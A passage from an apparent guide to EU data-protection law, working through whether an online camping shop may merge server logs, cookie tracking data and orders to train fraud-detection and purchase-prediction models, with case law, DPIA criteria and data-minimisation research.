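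EU governments want something similar in the Digital Omnibus. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent*, the Council's text of October 2026 keeps the general consent requirement in Article 5(3) and adds a closed list of exceptions:

- transmitting a communication
- providing a service that the user requested
- measuring the site's own audience
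- measuring the audience of media services
- keeping the service or the device secure
- measuring how contextual advertisements perform, meaning those matched to the page on display, without profiling or data from earlier visits

Each operation must be "solely related to and strictly necessary for" its purpose, and the company may later process the data only for that purpose. The Commission had asked only that the operation be necessary.

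Cornelißen sets out the conditions for a site's own audience measurement. The data must be anonymous and aggregated. The site may use a contractor to collect them, but may not pass them to third parties, link them with outside data or use them for anything else. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that an earlier draft gave analytics from other websites and apps as an example of data that a site could not combine with its own.

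The shop's logs and order records may not count as outside data, since they are its own, but the shop would still lose the exception because a row for each visitor is not an aggregate and predicting who will buy a tent is not measuring an audience. It could count how many people opened the tent page without needing their consent, but it would need consent, which it had not sought, once it copied the same events into the joined table. The result would be the same today under the CNIL's rules, and their bar on cross-referencing leaves less room for argument.

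The change would help sites that only count visitors. For example, the Council of the EU currently asks visitors to its website for permission to set cookies for anonymous, aggregated statistics, and under its own proposal it might no longer have to.

The Council would also require a one-click refusal button and forbid sites from asking again for the same purpose for four months after a refusal. The Commission had proposed six months. Another change would make data protection authorities responsible for enforcing the cookie rule, so the shop would no longer risk facing two regulators.

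The governments dropped the Commission's most ambitious proposal, which would have made websites obey a choice that users set once in their browser. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, the technologist Berjon argues that such browser signals are a good form of simplification and serve users and businesses better than banners. Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*, reports that a coalition wants the signals restored and made binding for each controller and each purpose. A signal that distinguished between purposes would suit a pipeline that merges server logs with tracking data, because its operator needs to know whether a visitor agreed to the merging as well as to being counted.

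### When a visitor refuses

If the visitor of 14 October had clicked "refuse" on the first visit, the shop would still be allowed to run its site and sell the tent, but it would lose most of the behavioural columns.

| Information | May the shop collect it after a refusal? |
|---|---|
| IP address, time, page, status code and browser description in the log | Yes, to run and secure the site |
| Visitor number in the log | No, because it comes from the analytics cookie |
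| Scrolling, clicks, mouse movement and time on page | No |
| Session recording or device fingerprint for analysis | No |
| Basket and login cookies | Yes, but only for the basket and the login |
| A cookie that remembers the refusal | Yes, if it holds only the choice and no unique number |
| The order, with name and address | Yes, because the customer supplies it to buy the tent |

A shop may read its login cookie without consent only to keep the customer logged in. If it also reads the cookie for analysis, it needs consent for the analysis. This applies even if the shop doesn't use the vendor's script and instead rebuilds much of the visit by having its server write the customer's account number into every log line.

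The pipeline must also keep the refusal attached to the data. When the visitor refuses, the vendor's script should not load, and if an analytics cookie remains from an earlier visit, the shop should delete it. The choice cookie then says "no", and the servers can copy that one word into each line:

```
203.0.113.42 [14/Oct/2026:19:42:07 +0200] "GET /tents/ridge-2" 200 "...Firefox/150.0" vid=none analytics=no
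```

Unless a visitor's refusal is marked in the log, the looser match could undo it. If one person in an office refuses and a colleague with the same standard browser accepts, the match may add the first person's page views to the colleague's row. The warehouse must therefore leave out every line marked "no" before matching. Lines from before a visitor has answered the banner should carry their own mark, such as "unset", because the lack of a refusal does not count as consent.

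For people who accept, the shop needs a fuller record:

```
{"visitor_id": "7f3a91c2", "time": "2026-10-02T10:31:22Z", "banner_version": "14", "count_visits": "yes", "merge_and_predict": "no", "withdrawn": null}
```

This visitor agreed to be counted but refused to have their tracking data merged with the server logs. The version number lets the shop show later exactly which text the visitor saw. The vendor can keep collecting this visitor's events for the visit statistics, but its nightly file should include both answers with each event so that the warehouse can keep the events out of the joined table.

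People may withdraw their consent, so the data warehouse should check the list of withdrawals each night before it rebuilds the table. Under Article 7 of the GDPR, a withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, but the shop must stop any processing that depended on the consent. If it only stopped the tracking script and left the old events in the table, the next training run would use them again.

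## Choosing a lawful basis for merging the data and training a model

When a visitor refuses the analytics cookie, the shop still has their server log entries and any orders they place. The cookie rule doesn't stop the shop from merging these records and training a model on them. Article 6 of the GDPR determines whether the shop may do so, and it may allow one use of the data but not another.

### Separating the purposes

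The EDPB (2024) addressed training in Opinion 28/2024, which answers questions from the Irish data protection authority about AI models. It considers that the stages of developing and using a model may be one processing activity or several, so a controller should first identify each activity and then explain its purpose in some detail.

The stages also affect different people. Someone who visited the shop once in August may have a row in the training table for 1 September and never receive a score. A visitor who first arrives in October receives a score from a model trained without their data. The EDPB wants authorities to consider the risks to each group separately.

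| Activity | What the shop wants from it | Lawful basis to consider first |
|---|---|---|
| Security logging | Repair pages and catch intruders | Legitimate interest |
| Analytics | See which pages people use | Consent, which the cookie needs anyway |
| Merging | One row per visitor, for a particular model | The basis for the model that will use the row |
| Training | A model that recognises likely fraud or likely buyers | Legitimate interest for fraud; for purchases, it depends on the data |
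| Prediction | A score for a current order or visitor | As for training, but with a separate assessment because the score affects somebody |

The first row is the easiest. In *Breyer*, the CJEU accepted that a website operator may have a legitimate interest in keeping its site working after a visit has ended. That doesn't cover every security measure. According to the National Law Review, the EDPB warned in its 2024 draft guidelines on legitimate interest that some security tools analyse communications extensively, which weighs against the company.

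Merging is different because it always serves some further purpose. The shop can't assess the merger until it knows what that purpose is. If the shop lawfully built a joined table to catch fraud, storing it in the same warehouse doesn't entitle the marketing team to use it.

### Reusing security logs for prediction

The shop has months of logs that it kept for repairs and security. Article 5 forbids it to reuse them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes, and Article 6(4) explains how to judge compatibility. The shop can skip this test if the person has consented to the new purpose or if certain EU or national laws provide for the reuse. Otherwise it must consider at least five factors, which apply differently to its two models.

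| Factor in Article 6(4) | Logs reused to detect fraud | Logs reused to predict purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old purpose and the new one | Close, since both protect the shop from abuse | Weak, since repairing a page has little to do with selling a tent |
| Context of the collection and relationship with the person | Customers expect a shop to check payments | Most visitors don't know the logs exist and can't switch them off |
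| Nature of the data | Mostly IP addresses, times and failed logins | Page addresses, some of which may hint at health or religion |
| Possible consequences | The shop may delay or refuse an order | The shop sends a voucher or doesn't, and keeps a profile of the person's interests |
| Safeguards | Codes in place of account numbers, and few people with access | The same |

No single factor decides the matter. Fraud detection looks compatible, while purchase prediction probably isn't, mainly because of the first two rows.

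The CJEU applied the test in *Digi* (C-77/21, 2022). A Hungarian internet and television provider had copied customer data into a test database after a technical fault. The Court looked for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the original purpose and the new one, and thought that testing and correcting errors had such a link with serving subscribers. The shop could not show such a link for its vouchers.

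If the old logs fail the test, the shop can ask its customers for consent or start again with new data. To start again, it would add purchase prediction to its privacy notice, choose a lawful basis for it and use only log lines recorded after the change. If the new notice appeared on 1 December 2026, the shop could not train its first model until the end of January, because each row needs 30 days of history followed by 30 days to see who bought something.

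According to Recital 50, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, a compatible reuse needs no separate lawful basis. The shop should document one anyway, because it has to justify the training and the scores if somebody complains. If the EDPB is right, the shop can't use the compatibility test for the tracking events. In its 2021 guidelines on connected vehicles, the Board took the view that a company needs fresh consent, or a law that permits the reuse, before using data collected under the cookie rule for another purpose.

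### Consent and contract

Consent is the best basis for the full merger. The shop already needs consent for the cookie, so the same banner can ask a second question about the merger, and customers who agree are unlikely to be surprised by it. But many people refuse and others withdraw later. Those who accept may also behave differently from the rest, so a model trained only on them may score other visitors inaccurately.

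Some lawyers think companies ask for consent too often. Etienne Wery's *Intérêt légitime et RGPD* (2026) describes asking for consent as almost a reflex, even though consent is hard to obtain and easy to withdraw. *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), from the French authority CNIL, notes that consent is often difficult to get from large numbers of people or from people whose data a company collected indirectly. The difficulty with indirect collection hardly applies to the shop, which deals with its visitors directly on its own pages and already shows them a banner.

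The contract basis is attractive because it requires no consent banner or weighing of interests and gives customers no right to object. It covers the name and address on a parcel but not a purchase score, because the shop can sell and deliver a tent without the score. Adding a clause on predictions to the terms of sale does not change this, since the CJEU looks at whether the contract could work without the processing.

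The other three grounds in Article 6 are of little use to the shop. Its scores aren't needed to protect anyone's life, it has no public task, and no law requires it to predict tent sales.

### The legitimate interest test

Most disputes over the lawful basis concern legitimate interest. *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), the EDPB's guidance on this basis, says that a company should neither treat it as a last resort nor choose it automatically because it seems less restrictive than the others. The guidance had been a draft since October 2024, and the Board adopted the final version (2.0) on 10 November 2026 after a public consultation.

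The company must satisfy three conditions, and it has to assess and document them before the processing starts:

1. It, or a third party, pursues a legitimate interest. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real at the time, so "we may find a use for it" is not enough.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest. It is not if the company could reasonably achieve the same thing just as effectively by means that intrude less on people's rights.
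3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's interest. This depends on the effect on them, what they could reasonably expect and any extra protection the company provides.

An interest differs from a purpose. Wery cites the guidelines' example of a company whose interest is to promote its products and whose purpose is direct marketing. The shop's interest would be to sell more camping equipment, and its model's purpose would be to choose who gets a voucher.

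According to Wery, the final version of the Board's guidelines gives commercial interests more recognition than the draft did, though not all of them equal weight. In the balancing test, companies should also count a project's benefits and the protective measures that the GDPR already requires. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB had said that companies should not confuse these compulsory measures with the extra ones they adopt to tip the balance, and the CNIL's guidance makes the same distinction. The shop's access controls and deletion schedule may therefore help it under the new guidelines but carry little weight with an authority that still follows the older approach. It is safer to have at least one safeguard that the law doesn't require.

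Wery also thinks it is still unclear how far an authority may replace a company's reasonable weighing of interests with its own.

### What the CJEU held on combining data

The main judgment on merging data is *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the 2023 case about Meta linking people's visits to other websites to their Facebook accounts. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had found that Meta's users had not validly consented, so the CJEU examined the other possible justifications. It left the final assessment of the facts to the German court.

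The Court first considered the contract basis. It held that processing is necessary for a contract only if the company could not provide the main thing it promised without that processing. Personalised content is useful to Facebook's users, but Meta could apparently offer them the network without it. Linking data across Meta's own services also appeared unnecessary, because people can use each service separately.

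Direct marketing can be a legitimate interest, but the Court held that Facebook's users could not reasonably expect Meta to process their data for personalised advertising without their consent, even though the network is free. The users' rights therefore overrode Meta's interest. The Court added that the processing covered potentially unlimited data and could make people feel that their private lives were under constant surveillance. It did not rule out product improvement as a legitimate interest but doubted that it could justify processing on that scale.

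Network security was the strongest of the interests Meta relied on. The Court accepted it as a legitimate interest and left the German court to check whether Meta needed data from outside Facebook to pursue it.

Under the formal ruling, which the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) reproduces in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a company that merges data on the basis of legitimate interest must show that it has told people which interest it pursues, that it processes no more data than is strictly necessary, and that people's rights do not override its interest. The Court also thought that a company relying on consent should let people agree separately to the use of data from outside the service.

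The shop is much smaller than Meta, isn't dominant in its market and joins records from only one website, so the Court's concern about constant surveillance applies poorly to it. But the shop would still be linking people's browsing to their named accounts to sell them things, and most visitors would not expect server logs to be used that way. If the vendor offered to add visits to its other clients' websites, the shop would come much closer to Meta's position, and relying on legitimate interest for that merger would not be safe.

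### What the CJEU held on commercial interests

The Dutch authority had long held that a purely commercial interest could never be legitimate. It fined the KNLTB, the Dutch tennis association, €525,000 on that basis, datenschutz notizen reports. The association had sold members' data to two sponsors, one of them a gambling company, and both used the data for advertising.

In *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (C-621/22, 2024), the CJEU rejected the Dutch authority's general rule and held that a commercial interest can be legitimate as long as it is not against the law. Simmons & Simmons stresses in *ECJ rules on commercial interests as legitimate interest* (2024) that no statute has to recognise the interest first. Helbing points out in *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-621/22, Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* that the court still kept the other two conditions strict. It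 wanted the Dutch court to consider the risk that gambling advertisements would lead some members into addiction, a harm well beyond the disclosure itself.

On necessity, the Court observed that the association could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they wanted their data passed on. The option of asking rules out legitimate interest only if it would achieve the purpose "just as effectively". Without that limit, legitimate interest could have almost no role in retail, because any shop can ask its customers. Asking for permission would defeat the purpose of fraud detection, since a thief with a stolen card would say no. A voucher scheme can still run on the customers who say yes, though it will reach fewer people.

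### What the authorities say about AI training

In the 2024 opinion, the EDPB applied the three conditions to AI models. It gave fraud detection as an example of an interest that may be legitimate. On necessity, it said that a company does not need personal data if a model without them would achieve the purpose, and it told authorities to look at the amount of personal data involved.

The Board listed combining datasets among the factors that can make the effect on people more severe, along with the scale of the processing, the volume of data about each person and the presence of children. Publishing the plan in a privacy policy does not prove that people could expect it.

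Several of its suggested safeguards would suit the shop:

- a gap between collecting the data and training on them, so that people have time to exercise their rights
- an opt-out that people can use before the training starts, without giving a reason
- a published summary of how the company weighed the interests
- codes that prevent anyone from combining data by individual identifier

The last safeguard would make the joined table impossible, because the visitor number links the data in each row. The Board accepts that this safeguard may be unsuitable if the company shows a reasonable need to gather different data about the same person. The shop would therefore have to explain why its model needs one row per visitor.

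The CNIL published its recommendations for AI developers in June 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The CNIL expects most private developers to rely on legitimate interest, and it would normally accept interests such as improving a product or detecting fraud. It gives more weight to precisely defined interests. "Providing new services to its users" is too broad, so the shop would do better with "reducing losses from stolen cards".

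The CNIL also gives more weight to a commercial project that serves other people. For example, when a private company develops a system against online property fraud, users and the public share its interest in reducing fraud. By contrast, an online coaching service that wants to train a chatbot on clients' conversations needs their consent, because the clients expect confidentiality.

### The test applied to fraud detection

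Suppose thieves placed 180 orders with stolen cards last year, costing the shop €60,000. The shop wants to train a model on server logs and orders to flag suspicious payments for staff to check.

The interest in preventing fraud is real and specific, and Recital 47 of the GDPR expressly recognises it as legitimate. It carries more weight because honest cardholders also benefit.

To test necessity, the shop should compare the model with a simpler method. Suppose a fixed rule that flags any IP address trying five cards within an hour would have caught 70 of the 180 orders, while the model would have caught 130 with the same number of false alarms. The rule is less intrusive but also less effective, so the model passes the necessity test. Adding mouse movements and scrolling would have raised the total to 133. The shop should leave these tracking events out, because three more orders, worth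 about €1,000, are a poor reason to record the movements of 200,000 visitors a month, and the script would probably need their consent as well.

The balance then depends mostly on how being flagged by mistake affects honest customers. A customer who pays by card expects some checking, and a phone call from the shop is a modest inconvenience. An automatic refusal with no explanation would be harder to defend. If staff check each flagged order within a day and the marketing team has no access to the table, the shop has a good case for relying on legitimate interest.

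### The test applied to purchase prediction

Under the tennis judgment, the shop's wish to sell more tents without giving everyone a discount can be a legitimate interest. The other two conditions are harder to meet, and become harder with each data source the shop adds.

Suppose a model that uses only past orders would bring in €30,000 of extra profit a year, and one that uses the full joined table would bring in €34,000. The first model is less effective, so the shop could argue that it needs the second. But it would then have to justify tracking every visitor in detail for an extra €4,000 a year.

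Customers' expectations support the same conclusion. Someone who bought a tent in May probably expects the shop to keep a record of the purchase and perhaps to offer them a sleeping bag. They are unlikely to expect the shop to use a log of failed page loads, or the time they spent reading about tent poles, to estimate whether they will pay full price. The shop can argue that customers benefit from the vouchers, but only those with mid-range scores get one, and its most loyal customers pay more because the model has identified them as loyal.

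| Data in the purchase model | Probable lawful basis | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Past orders only | Legitimate interest | Limited data from an existing relationship, with an easy opt-out |
| Past orders and new log lines without visitor numbers | Legitimate interest is arguable | The notice must mention it, and the logs add intrusion for an uncertain gain |
| Past orders, logs and tracking events | Consent | The events come from a cookie, and few people would expect the merger |

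The visitor in the worked example agreed to be counted but refused to have their data merged for predictions. The shop can't add their events to the table by relying on legitimate interest instead. Offering people a choice and then ignoring their answer would mislead them, which the GDPR's fairness principle forbids.

Even if the score is lawful, sending the voucher by email is also subject to the ePrivacy Directive. The Directive generally requires consent for marketing emails, with an exception for existing customers who receive offers for similar products and can easily opt out. Wery notes that these rules and the intrusiveness of the marketing still matter under the new guidelines.

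### The ban on large platforms combining data

The Digital Markets Act leaves the largest platforms little choice of lawful basis for merging data. Article 5(2) prohibits gatekeepers, the very large platform companies that the Commission has designated, from combining personal data from a core service, such as a search engine or social network, with data from their other services or from third parties, unless they offer the user a specific choice and the user consents. The same rule applies to using data from a core service in their other services, or the reverse. If the user refuses, the gatekeeper must wait a year before asking again for the same purpose. Gatekeepers cannot rely on contract or legitimate interest instead.

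The CNIL points out that the ban can apply when a gatekeeper builds a training dataset. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under this article. Meta had offered Facebook and Instagram users a choice between letting it combine their data for personalised advertising and paying for a subscription.

The shop is far too small to be a gatekeeper. The ban would still affect it if its vendor belonged to a gatekeeper, because the vendor would then need the visitors' consent before adding the shop's events to data from its other services.

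### What the shop must tell people

Article 13 requires the shop to state its purposes, the lawful basis for each, and any legitimate interest it relies on. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) stress that companies must give this information when they obtain the data. A pop-up that explains a voucher to the customer who receives it comes too late. If the shop later wants to use the data for a new purpose, it must tell people before it does so.

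A usable notice for the smallest purchase model could read:

> We use your past orders to estimate how likely you are to buy from us in the next 30 days. This helps us decide who receives a discount voucher. We do this because we have a legitimate interest in increasing sales without discounting every order. You can opt out at any time without giving a reason.

The notice for the fraud model would be a separate paragraph that states its own legitimate interest. "We use your data to improve our services and for security" would not be enough for either notice.

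### The right to object

People can withdraw their consent. If a company relies on legitimate interest instead, they have a right to object under Article 21, which takes two forms, one stronger than the other.

The right to object to processing for direct marketing is absolute, so the customer need not give a reason and the shop cannot refuse. The right expressly covers profiling related to the marketing, so the shop must stop both sending vouchers and calculating the customer's purchase score. It should also leave the customer out of the model's next training table, since training the model is arguably processing for the same purpose.

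For other uses, including fraud detection, the customer must object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The shop then has to stop using the data unless it can show compelling reasons that override the customer's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. A customer who works abroad and whose orders are flagged every month because they come from foreign IP addresses has good grounds to object. The shop could reply that it can't let people opt out of fraud checks, but it would have a stronger case if it marked the account as verified and kept the customer's travel history out of the model.

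The shop must draw attention to the right clearly and separately from other information, no later than its first communication with the person. A line at the bottom of a privacy policy will not do. In the warehouse, the objection needs its own column, because a customer may object to vouchers and have no complaint about fraud checks:

```
{"account": "48213", "objects_to_marketing": "yes", "objects_to_fraud_checks": "no", "date": "2026-11-03"}
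```

### The proposed article on AI

The Digital Omnibus would add an article on AI to the GDPR, which the Commission proposed as Article 88c and the Council's text renumbers as Article 88bis. According to Cornelißen's summary, the Council's version would permit companies to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest when they develop or operate an AI system or model. The article is not limited to chatbots, and the shop's purchase model would probably count as an AI system.

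The main argument for the article is legal certainty. Cornelißen notes that AI companies already rely on legitimate interest for training, but that lawyers dispute whether they can. The new rule would settle this, so a company would no longer have to fear that one national authority would reject a basis that another accepts. According to Rudl, the Council also wants the Commission to report on whether the GDPR's demands on small and medium-sized firms are proportionate.

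The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the Council has approved a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. On its reading, the law would assume that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, so companies could use decades-old chats and posts without asking, including those of people who were never their customers. Max Schrems, the group's founder, calls this the biggest gift member states have ever made to the large American technology companies. The group also considers the safeguards in the text empty, because they refer to duties companies already have.

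The group goes too far in suggesting that all processing for AI would automatically be lawful, because Article 6(1)(f) requires weighing the company's interests against those of the people whose data it uses, and Cornelißen reads the Council's text as keeping that requirement. Its criticism of the safeguards is stronger, because the Commission's draft would have given people an unconditional right to object, whereas the Council's text refers to Article 21, under which most objections need a reason. An authority might also hesitate to rule against a company once the law names AI as a proper use of legitimate interest. The article's effect depends on whether courts treat it as a reminder of the existing test or as a reason to favour AI processing when they apply that test.

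Berjon disputes that the change would bring legal certainty. Writing in September about the Commission's version, he thought it would create new doubts that large companies can pay lawyers to resolve and smaller European ones can't. The shop is a fair test of his argument. It would no longer need to show that building an AI model can be a legitimate interest, but since the tennis judgment that was already the easy part of relying on this basis.

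The rest of the shop's work would stay the same:

- It would still have to show that it needs the data and that its customers' rights do not outweigh its interest.
- Customers could still object, and their objections to direct marketing would still be final.
- The vendor's script would still need consent under the cookie rule for anything beyond the permitted exceptions.
- Gatekeepers would still need consent to combine data under the Digital Markets Act.

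The Council would also allow sensitive data to remain in training data only if they had ended up there incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The shop's list of halal and gluten-free orders would not qualify if the shop had included it on purpose.

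## Assessing the risk and limiting what is merged

A lawful basis lets the shop build a table for a stated purpose, but it does not determine how much data the table may contain or how long the shop may keep it. Before joining any records, the shop must also check whether it needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written assessment of the risks to the people in the data. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a DPIA before any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms.

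### When the shop needs a DPIA

Article 35 gives three examples of high risk: extensive automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, large-scale use of special-category data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. A camping shop that sends vouchers does not clearly fit any of them, but the list is not exhaustive. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), to which its successor, the EDPB, still refers companies, add nine screening criteria. Processing that meets two of the criteria will usually need a DPIA, and sometimes meeting one is enough.

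| Criterion | Purchase model with logs and tracking data | Fraud model with logs and orders |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring, including profiling | Yes | Yes |
| Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | No, because little depends on a voucher | Not while staff check each flagged order |
| Systematic monitoring | Yes, because the script follows each visit | Probably, because the logs cover every request |
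| Sensitive or highly personal data | Possibly, because some pages hint at health or religion | Possibly, if the table holds payment details |
| Large scale | Probably, with 200,000 visitors a month | Probably |
| Matching datasets in a way people would not expect | Yes | Less clearly, since customers expect payment checks |
| Vulnerable people | Not specifically, though some visitors may be children | The same |
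| Innovative technology | No | No |
| Preventing people from using a service or entering a contract | No | Yes, if a false alarm can cost a customer the order |

The purchase model clearly meets three criteria and probably a fourth, so the shop needs a DPIA for it. It is less certain how many the fraud model meets, but the need for a DPIA is still fairly clear, and the Working Party recommends one even in doubtful cases.

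The Working Party gives the example of a website that advertises vintage car parts to people based on what they viewed or bought there. This processing probably needs no DPIA, as it meets only the scoring criterion. A purchase model that uses only past orders is similar. Adding the logs and tracking events brings in the monitoring and matching criteria too, so the DPIA becomes compulsory largely because of the merger.

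National authorities also publish lists of operations that always need a DPIA, and the shop should check its own country's list first. If it concludes that it doesn't need a DPIA, it should record its reasons and the view of its data protection officer, the GDPR adviser that some organisations must appoint. A company that skips a compulsory DPIA, or does it badly, risks a fine in the lower of the GDPR's two tiers.

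One DPIA can cover several similar operations, but the two models have different purposes and can harm people in different ways, so the shop should write two. The vendor must provide information about its part of the processing, but the shop remains responsible for the DPIAs. A pipeline that is already running may also need a DPIA, for example if the shop starts to use the data for a new purpose.

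### What a good assessment contains

Article 35 requires a description of the processing and its purposes, an assessment of whether it is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks to people, and the measures that address those risks. In April 2026 the EDPB published a draft template for recording this information, which was open for comments until 9 June, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* (2026). Companies may choose their own method of assessment.

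The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) separates risks that exist even when everything works as planned from risks that arise when something goes wrong. Companies tend to think of the second kind, such as a stolen database. For the shop, the first kind includes a loyal customer paying more because the model has identified them as loyal, and a page view that suggests an illness.

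The shop then scores each risk for likelihood and severity, and often multiplies the two scores. On a scale of one to four, the looser match that puts a colleague's visits in a customer's row might score four for likelihood and one for severity. Theft of the joined table might score one for likelihood and four for severity. Both risks have a combined score of four, but the EDPB warns that a very severe risk may be unacceptable even if it is unlikely. The shop should therefore look at severity on its own before it ranks the risks by combined score.

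After adding further measures, the shop estimates the remaining risk and chooses one of four outcomes: abandon the project, consult the data protection authority, go ahead as planned, or go ahead once it has met stated conditions. If the remaining risk is still high, the shop must consult the authority before processing starts.

| Part of the DPIA | Weak entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Improving the customer experience" | Choose which of the visitors who agreed to the merger receive a voucher |
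| Necessity | "The model needs the data" | Compares the planned table with a model that uses past orders only, and gives the accuracy of both |
| Risks | "Hackers could steal the data" | Also covers mistaken matches, revealing page views and higher prices for loyal customers |
| Measures | "We take security seriously" | Marks each measure as planned, partly in place or working, with a responsible person and a date |
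| Decision | "Low risk" | Go ahead once the nightly deletion job has passed its test; signed by the managing director |

The shop should write its DPIA before the marketing team starts sending vouchers, because afterwards it can only defend choices it has already made. It should ask customers for their views where appropriate, for instance through a short survey. If it decides not to, it should explain why in the DPIA. A customer's consent to merging their data does not count as consultation.

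### Schrems v Meta

Data minimisation prevents a company from collecting data merely because they could be useful later. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), this in a way rejects many big data business models. The most important ruling on data minimisation for merged data is the CJEU's *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), generally known as *Schrems v Meta*.

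The case again concerned Meta's data about people's visits to other companies' websites. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, these included the websites of political parties and some aimed at gay people. Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, received advertisements for an Austrian politician and others aimed at a gay audience. He sued in Austria in 2014. According to noyb's *CJEU* (2024), Meta treated all the data it held as one pool for advertising, with some Facebook data going back to 2004.

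The Court held that, in targeted advertising, data minimisation forbids a controller to combine, analyse and process all the personal data it has obtained with no time limit and no distinction between types of data. This applies whether the data came from the person or from others, and whether the company collected them on its own platform or elsewhere. Storing users' data for advertising without any time limit is disproportionate in every case. Where a company sets a limit, national courts judge whether the period is reasonable.

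The ruling does not set a retention period that the shop could adopt. It also mentions a social network only as an example of a controller, so smaller companies cannot assume that it doesn't apply to them. A shop that drops some fields and deletes the rest after a year is in a very different position from Meta, but it has to be able to explain its choice of fields and retention period.

noyb argues that the limit applies even to people who have consented to personalised advertising. It was a party's ally in the case, but the argument is sound, because the Article 5 principles apply whichever lawful basis a company uses. A visitor who accepts the merger on the shop's banner has not agreed to let the shop keep every click for good.

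The case ended in the Austrian Supreme Court. According to the summary in noyb's *Austrian Supreme Court* (2025), the court ruled that Meta may not process sensitive data together with other data unless an exception in Article 9 applies, even if Meta does not collect the sensitive data on purpose or is technically unable to separate them. This gives the shop another reason to record visits to the halal and gluten-free pages only as "food" before the join.

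### How much data a model needs

Computer scientists have tried to define "necessary" in a way that a company can measure. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) ties the purpose of a recommendation system to its accuracy and tests how much of each person's history the system needs.

The researchers took about 2,500 users of MovieLens, a film rating service, each with at least 45 ratings, and checked the results on a second dataset of ratings for places. They gave the system the full rating histories of 70 percent of the users. For the other 30 percent, they gave it between 1 and 100 ratings per person and tested its predictions of other ratings they had held back. They measured error in stars, on a rating scale from 0.5 to 5, with extra weight on large mistakes.

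| Ratings the system saw per person, chosen at random | Share of ratings withheld | Error, nearest-neighbour method | Error, matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| All | 0% | 0.915 | 0.818 |

The nearest-neighbour method predicts from the ratings of similar users, while matrix factorisation summarises each user and film in a short list of numbers. With 15 ratings per person, matrix factorisation lost almost no accuracy. This result somewhat overstates how well minimisation works, because the system still had everyone else's full history. Ratings also cluster in the middle of the scale, which keeps the errors small.

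Some individuals had large losses in quality that the averages did not show. The effect varied most among people with short histories and people whose tastes resembled few others'. None of the characteristics that Biega and colleagues examined explained well who would have these losses. They therefore distinguish between maintaining average quality and maintaining quality for every user, which requires more data. The GDPR does not specify which a company should aim for.

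Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, asked when a company should stop collecting. Their method gathers data in batches, and after each batch it estimates how much further data would improve the model. It stops when the expected gain falls below a threshold that the company has set. The estimate uses the formula

error = a × x^(−b)

where x is the amount of training data, and a and b are numbers fitted to the results so far. If b is 0.5, doubling the data cuts the error by 29 percent. If b is 0.05, doubling the data cuts it by only about 3 percent. The method fits a and b separately for three phases: too little data for a useful model, steady improvement, and diminishing returns. A single curve for all three made further collection look more worthwhile than it was. In the film and place ratings that Shanmugam and colleagues used,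 a tenth of the data was enough to leave the first phase. They argue that collection in the last phase is hard to justify as necessary.

They also found that when software picked the most informative values to request, it took most of them from a small group of users. For individual users, more data often made the predictions worse.

In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) went further by removing individual cells from a table, so the training data might include one customer's age and another's account balance. Their software searched for the smallest set of cells that kept the loss of accuracy under a set limit. On records of 11,162 bank customers from a telemarketing campaign, it could keep only 18.75 percent of the data with a 2 percent drop in accuracy, or 6.25 percent with a 5 percent drop.

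Five runs each removed three quarters of the bank data, but the data they kept overlapped by at most about a quarter, so no single minimum set emerged. A company that shows its data are sufficient has therefore not shown that a less intrusive selection would be insufficient.

Ganesh and colleagues then attacked the reduced tables. In the re-identification test, an attacker with the original records tried to match them to the reduced ones. In a second dataset of handwritten digits, the attacker still succeeded almost every time with most reduction methods, even after the software had removed about 80 percent of the data. The bank records were harder to match, though the results varied. Dropping whole fields did little to prevent matches in either dataset, because the remaining fields could still single people out. Removing people at random reduced matches in proportion to the number removed.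 The test assumes an attacker who already has the full records, which few thieves would, though somebody with access to the shop's warehouse might.

When the researchers also penalised fields with many distinct values, the risk of re-identification on the digits fell by more than half with the same loss of accuracy. They warn that minimisation tends to discard records that resemble the majority, which would leave minorities more exposed, but they did not measure this and left it for future work.

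Research in this area has grown since. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) surveys it and classifies methods partly by where in the pipeline a company cuts the data and which attacker it wants to guard against. Where the shop cuts data matters because a field that the script never records cannot leak from the vendor, while one that the shop removes just before training has already passed through the vendor and the warehouse.

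None of these experiments used server logs joined to tracking data, so the shop cannot apply their percentages to its own model. It can still use their method of setting a limit on the acceptable loss and then removing data until the model reaches that limit.

### Testing the shop's fields

The shop can do this in five steps:

1. State what the model predicts, and decide how much accuracy the shop is willing to lose.
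2. Train the model with and without each group of fields.
3. Drop the fields that make little difference, and make the others less detailed.
4. Train on fewer people until the loss reaches the limit.
5. Set a retention period for each source.

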